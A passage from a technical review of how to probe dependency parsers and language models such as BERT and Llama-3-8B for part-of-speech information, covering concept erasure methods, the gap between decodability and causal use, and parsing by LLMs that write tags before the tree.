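Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, make this objection to INLP in general. They prove that a classifier trained to predict a property may also rely on features of the main task, even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy, because the extra features can widen the margin between classes. INLP then damages the main task's features. In their text classification experiments, INLP removed more of these features as the correlation between property and task grew,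 until the main-task classifier was no better than chance. INLP could therefore lower accuracy on the main task even if the model did not use the property, making the property look used.

Their proof doesn't cover LEACE, which trains no classifier. But LEACE has to make the class means equal along every direction, including those that only correlate with the tag, so a better eraser can't remove the ambiguity.

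Elazar and colleagues' second control wouldn't remove this problem either. After erasing a property, they supplied its gold values and retrained the output layer. For coarse word classes, accuracy recovered to 97%, which they took as evidence that the erasure had removed little else of importance. In a parser, a gold DET tag almost determines the relation det, so LAS would recover whether the scorer had been using the word class or the relation.

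A better approach is to erase tag differences only among words with the same relation. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar, training each round's classifier on examples from a single class of the main task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes erasing a property globally from erasing it within each class of the task. For a parser, the eraser would remove the directions that separate nouns, pronouns and proper nouns among subjects, then do the same for objects and every other relation. If LAS still fell more than in the control, the parser would be using information about word class that the relation doesn't provide, such as that "she" hardly ever takes a determiner.

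This leaves out word classes that coincide with a dependency relation, as DET does with det. If the hidden states encode both in the same directions, there may be no fact about which one the parser uses.

### Information that linear erasure leaves behind

A small drop in LAS would be ambiguous too, because INLP and LEACE only prevent linear classifiers from recovering the erased information. Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from a set of word vectors until a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49%, but a network with one hidden layer recovered it with 85% accuracy. A parser's projections are also non-linear, so its scorer might recover erased tags.

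*Shielded Representations* (2023) targets non-linear classifiers by repeatedly moving each vector to a point where a neural classifier can no longer tell the classes apart. But *LEACE* notes that erasers fitted against one kind of non-linear classifier have not worked well against others, and conjectures that a general solution that preserves the remaining information is infeasible. An erasure test can therefore give fairly good evidence that a parser uses a class, if the dependency relation can't explain the drop in parsing accuracy, but it gives weaker evidence that a parser doesn't use one.

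### Readable without effect, and effective without being readable

Results from 2025 and 2026 confirm that how easily information can be read from a model's hidden states is a poor guide to whether the model uses it, though these results come from transformers. Sakata and colleagues looked for relations such as "Paris is part of France" in four language models, then tried to change each model's answer by subtracting the direction for France and adding the one for Germany. For organisms and their biological groups, they read the right group from Qwen3 14B's hidden states 80% of the time but changed its answer only 12% of the time. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%.

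Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap within a single probe. The probe predicted from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B whether the model would answer "True" or "False" to factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer from those that mattered mainly to the probe. Removing 16 of the shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 of the probe's other features and 1% for 16 random ones. Even a probe that reads something the model uses may therefore get part of its accuracy from features with little influence on the model's output.

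*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared 32 transformers. It measured how well probes could recover dependency trees from each model and how often the model preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs that differ in one point of grammar. The probes' scores did not predict the models' preferences. Because the study only compared models, it gives weaker evidence about what each model uses than an intervention would.

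A model can also use information that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects in simple artificial images. While the model processed an image with one object, they replaced hidden states with those from an image with two, and vice versa. In the middle layers, replacing the state at one object's position could change the model's count, although a linear probe read the count poorly from such states. In the last layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but replacing the same states had no effect.

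A parser's low scores on pronouns or adjectives therefore don't show that its scorer ignores those classes.

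## Probing parsers built on pretrained language models

The 2021 parsers started from fastText vectors and had to learn from a treebank how words behave in context. Many newer parsers start from a pretrained transformer such as BERT, which has already learned much about context from raw text. In *75 Languages, 1 Model*, Kondratyuk and Straka (2019) replaced the BiLSTM with multilingual BERT, added a biaffine scorer, and fine-tuned the result, so training on trees also changed BERT's weights. In *Dependency Parsing is More Parameter-Efficient with Normalization*, Gajo, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) kept BERT frozen in their main experiments and trained up to three BiLSTM layers between BERT and the scorer.

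In both designs, the pretrained network (the encoder) carries information about word classes before the parser is trained on any trees. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, probed BERT models at 58 points in their pretraining. The tag probe already scored above 60% F1 on models with random weights, and by step 10,000 of 2 million it had passed 90% of its final score. Scores for closed classes levelled off early, while those for nouns kept improving. Tags are also among the easiest properties to detect in such networks. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 147 probing studies, fitted a regression to accuracy scores. Of the eight groups of phenomena it lists, the group of parts of speech and other lexical properties had the largest positive effect.

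A tagging head on a trained BERT parser will therefore score well even if parser training added no information about word classes. To find out what parser training added, a researcher has to run the same probe on the encoder before and after that training.

### Before and after parser training

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, made this comparison in English. They fine-tuned BERT inside a biaffine parser, froze it, and trained a new shallow classifier on it and another on the original BERT. The table gives the F1 for part-of-speech tags, calculated from the differences they report:

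| Network under the probe | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original BERT | 97.5 |
| BERT after parser training | 97.3 |
| BERT's embedding layer, which ignores context | 88.5 |
| BERT with random weights | 83.9 |

Parser training lowered the score by 0.22 points, less than the half-point variation between runs of the same probe. Parser training also raised the score for phrase labels by 4.35 points. Someone who had probed only the finished parser would have seen a score of 97.3 and might have credited parser training with knowledge that came entirely from pretraining.

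Merchant and colleagues also measured how similar BERT's vectors for pairs of words were before and after fine-tuning, and found that the encoder did change. The parser's vectors began to diverge from the original BERT's around layer 5 of 12, while training on question answering or on inference between sentences mostly changed the top layers. Training on parsing therefore changed more than half of the network, yet tags could be predicted from the vectors about as well as before. But there is only one score for all tags, so small gains on other tags could hide a loss on proper nouns, a category parsers hardly need.

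A score this close to the ceiling can hide other changes too. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, counted the non-overlapping clusters needed to group words so that each cluster held only one tag. Fewer clusters mean the tags are easier to separate. In a very small BERT, fine-tuning on tagging cut the number from 3,936 to 20, for a set of 17 tags, yet the accuracy of a new probe with hidden layers rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%. Fine-tuning on relation labels cut the number of clusters for relations from 653 to 46. Nobody seems to have counted tag clusters before and after parser training. Description length would be another way to look for such a change, since Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the code length for tags kept falling after F1 had levelled off.

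Even a clear rise would need a further control. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, trained Llama-3-8B further on ordinary text and probed it for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Their main interest was in adding sentences with words swapped for related ones, but the models that just reread the original sentences improved as well, by 1.5 points at the last layer and by almost nothing in the earliest ones. No trees were involved. So if tags become more readable after parser training, the cause could simply be more training on that kind of text. The fair comparison uses a third copy of the encoder:

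```
original = the pretrained encoder
tuned    = a copy fine-tuned inside a parser that receives no tags
control  = a copy trained equally long on the same sentences, without trees

for network in (original, tuned, control):
    freeze the network
    for each layer:
        train a new tagging head and record its accuracy on each tag

effect of learning to parse = accuracy on tuned − accuracy on control
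```

Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021) ran the opposite experiment in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* and got a different result. They fine-tuned BERT on several tasks and tracked how well a probe could recover dependency trees from layer 7. The trees became easier to recover after fine-tuning on parsing and harder after fine-tuning on tagging. Their explanation is that most words have a preferred tag and nearby words resolve most of the remaining ambiguity, so a tagger can do without the tree. A parser has more reason to keep the tags, because many relations depend on them.

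### How much Llama adds to its own word vectors

Bondielli and colleagues probed Llama-3-8B, a language model not trained to parse, for the 17 UPOS tags in GUM, an English UD treebank of about 252,000 words. They mainly studied a sparse autoencoder that turned each hidden state of 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, only a few of them active at a time. They ran linear probes on these features, on the hidden states at layer 30, and on the embedding layer, where each token has one fixed vector. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the separate tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

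| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Embedding layer | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Sparse features from layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Sparse features, with a random tag for each word form | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Thirty layers of context removed a third of the embedding probe's errors. Context can only help with words whose tag varies or whose fixed vector is uninformative, so a modest gain is plausible even for such a large model. Anyone who probes a parser built on such a model should therefore compare its score with 0.88, and ideally report accuracy separately for words like "can", whose tag varies.

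Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the random tags that word identity plays a minor role, but the embedding result makes this hard to accept as stated. The random-tag control only measures how well a probe can memorise words one by one, because a random tag for "dog" doesn't help with "cat". With real tags, a probe can also use the similarity between the vectors for "dog" and "cat", which requires no context. The 34-point gap does rule out memorising as the whole explanation. But a probe on context-free vectors was just as accurate as the probe on sparse features, so the accuracy figures are no evidence that those features add any information from the sentence.

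Llama's left-to-right attention probably lowered the score. Each of its hidden states depends only on the text up to that point, whereas BERT's depend on the whole sentence. "Light" is an adjective in "Light rain fell" and a noun in "Light is fading", but Llama's hidden states for it are identical at every layer, so no probe on those states can tag both correctly.

### Open and closed classes

A probe restricted to 498 of the sparse features did almost as well as one with all of them. The table shows its F1 for each tag, along with the number of features needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the words with that tag. (The numbers of features are calculated from percentages in the paper. The F1 scores cover 70% of the treebank's words, so they probably come from the training data and may be slightly too high.)

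| Group | Tag | F1 | Features needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | NOUN | 0.90 | 34 |
| | VERB | 0.90 | 52 |
| | ADJ | 0.85 | 81 |
| | PROPN | 0.83 | 60 |
| | ADV | 0.81 | 72 |
| | INTJ | 0.52 | 38 |
| Closed | CCONJ | 0.96 | 4 |
| | DET | 0.94 | 11 |
| | PRON | 0.94 | 20 |
| | AUX | 0.92 | 28 |
| | ADP | 0.91 | 16 |
| | NUM | 0.90 | 12 |
| | PART | 0.88 | 8 |
| | SCONJ | 0.75 | 17 |

Every closed class needs fewer features than any open class, and all but two of the closed classes have an F1 of at least 0.90. The split between closed and open classes is much cleaner than in the BiLSTM parsers, whose tagging heads did well on nouns and verbs but badly on pronouns and numerals. The difference makes sense if parsers lose distinctions that the tree doesn't require. A parser can treat "she" much like a noun, but a language model has to predict the next word, and the words that follow "she" are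 quite different from those that follow "child".

Subordinating conjunctions were among the parsers' best tags but are the worst closed class here. In English, words like "after" and "since" can be prepositions ("after lunch") or conjunctions ("after we ate"), depending on what follows. A BiLSTM parser reads in both directions and needs this distinction to build the tree. Llama has not seen the next word when it processes "after". This can't be the only reason for the contrast, since the parsers were tested on 11 other languages and their tagging heads had far less training.

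The small feature counts for closed classes are easy to overinterpret because, as Bondielli and colleagues point out, features that each detect one word can cover a class with a handful of fixed forms, without any general notion of a determiner or a conjunction. In their test sentences, the features for DET showed a single level of activity when the determiner was always "the", and gained structure only when the determiners varied.

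### Writing the tags before the tree

Language models can also parse by writing the tree out as text, and they can be told to write the tags first. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing*, fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the English Web Treebank (EWT), each of which gave its whole analysis in one reply. The first version wrote a single table with each word's tag, governor and relation. The second wrote a table with all the tags and then one with governors and relations. The third wrote tags, governors and relations in three passes.

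| Passes | Words recovered | Tagging accuracy | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.5 | 98.4 | 93.3 | 91.4 |
| Two (tags first) | 99.1 | 98.6 | 94.8 | 93.1 |
| Three | 99.6 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 93.5 |

UDPipe 2.0, a conventional parser, scored 91.5 LAS on the same data. The fine-tuned models with three passes also beat two conventional parsers in all 17 languages tested, but Matsuda and colleagues compared different numbers of passes only in English.

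Writing down tags could help even when the hidden states already contain them. In a model that reads from left to right, the hidden state for an early word is fixed before the model reads the rest of the sentence. The model writes that word's tag after reading the whole sentence, so the tag can take later words into account, and everything the model writes afterwards can refer back to it. A written tag is also definite and available from the first layer, like the gold tags in the 2021 masking experiment, which helped even on words whose class a probe could already recover.

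The figures don't isolate this effect, though. The one-pass table also contains tags, and each word's tag comes before its governor. For "Mary can open the can", the model writes that "Mary" is a proper noun governed by word 3 before it has tagged word 3 as a verb. So the experiment compares tagging each word just before attaching it with tagging the whole sentence first, and it includes no version without tags. The longer versions also make the model copy out the sentence again and write more text, which gives it more computation.

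Part of the gain comes from recovering more words. The one-pass version lost or garbled 1.5% of the words, against 0.4% with three passes. Dividing each LAS by the share of words recovered gives roughly 92.8, 93.9 and 93.9. This rough correction shrinks the gain from 2.1 points to about 1.1, and all of the remaining gain comes from moving the tags to the front.

A version that first copies the words without tags would show how much of the effect is due to the extra pass. Written tags also allow a much simpler test of whether the model uses word classes than erasing directions from hidden states. A researcher could change one tag from NOUN to VERB after the model writes it, let the model continue, and see whether the governors and relations change.

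Matsuda and colleagues also tracked accuracy during fine-tuning. Tagging was accurate almost from the start, while predictions of governors and relations improved gradually. They infer that the models could tag before fine-tuning, possibly because their training data included UD tags. This agrees with the probing results, which show that models never trained to parse encode word classes.

Without fine-tuning, language models still parse much less accurately than conventional parsers. Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026), in *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, gave two large open models three parsed example sentences and asked them to parse the EWT test set. The models reached 72.4 and 73.2 LAS with examples chosen for similar length and tag sequence, and both reached 70.5 with examples chosen for similar meaning. A conventional parser scored 88.0. The models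 were not given the predicted tags of the sentence they had to parse, so tags helped only in choosing examples. Compared with giving no examples, asking for free-text reasoning with one worked example raised LAS by 5.3 points in one model and lowered it by 1.2 in the other. Intermediate steps don't reliably help parsing, and the gain from predicting tags first may depend on training the model to use them.

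### Adapting the frozen-parser procedure

The core of the 2021 procedure still applies, as do the retrained-head check and the control tasks, but the ordinary tagger should now be built on the same encoder as the parser. Other steps need more thought.

Some of these parsers were trained with tags and would have to be retrained without them before being probed. Kondratyuk and Straka's parser learns to predict tags alongside trees, and Gajo and colleagues gave theirs gold tags when they trained it on UD.

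**Frozen encoders.** Parser training does not change a frozen encoder, so probing the encoder reveals nothing about parsing. One then has to compare the vectors that enter the BiLSTM layers with those that leave them.

Transformers split rare words into smaller tokens, while UD gives each word one tag. Kondratyuk and Straka used BERT's vector for the first piece and found that using the last piece or an average did no better or worse. Gajo and colleagues averaged the pieces because working with separate tokens had given much lower scores, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) also averages them. Bondielli and colleagues used the first piece in Llama to avoid diluting the information about word class. Using the first piece is riskier in a model that processes text from left to right. If "unhappily" is split into "un", "happi" and "ly", the state for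 "un" contains nothing about the ending that marks the word as an adverb, and only the state for "ly" can reflect the whole word.

**Many layers.** BERT has 12 layers and Llama-3-8B has 32, against three in the 2021 parsers. One option is a separate head for each layer, with the best layer chosen on development data, because choosing it on the test set would inflate the score. Another is a weighted mixture. Kondratyuk and Straka's parser computes one for each word j from the layers' vectors hᵢⱼ:

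eⱼ = c Σᵢ softmax(w)ᵢ hᵢⱼ

The parser learns the scale c and the weights w during training and uses the same values for every word. A tagging head trained on the parser's own mixture tests what information reaches the scorer, while a head that learns its own weights tests what the encoder contains. The results could be quite different for a word class that the parser doesn't need.

It is still safer to train the head on sentences that the parser has not seen. Zhou and Srikumar compared the distances between tags in training sentences and in test sentences. In a small BERT, the correlation between the two sets of distances fell from 0.96 to 0.72 after fine-tuning on tagging.

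Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probes for tags and for dependency relations use strongly overlapping directions in BERT. Erasing tag information from a BERT parser would therefore probably damage its information about relations too, making any drop in LAS as hard to interpret as in a BiLSTM parser.
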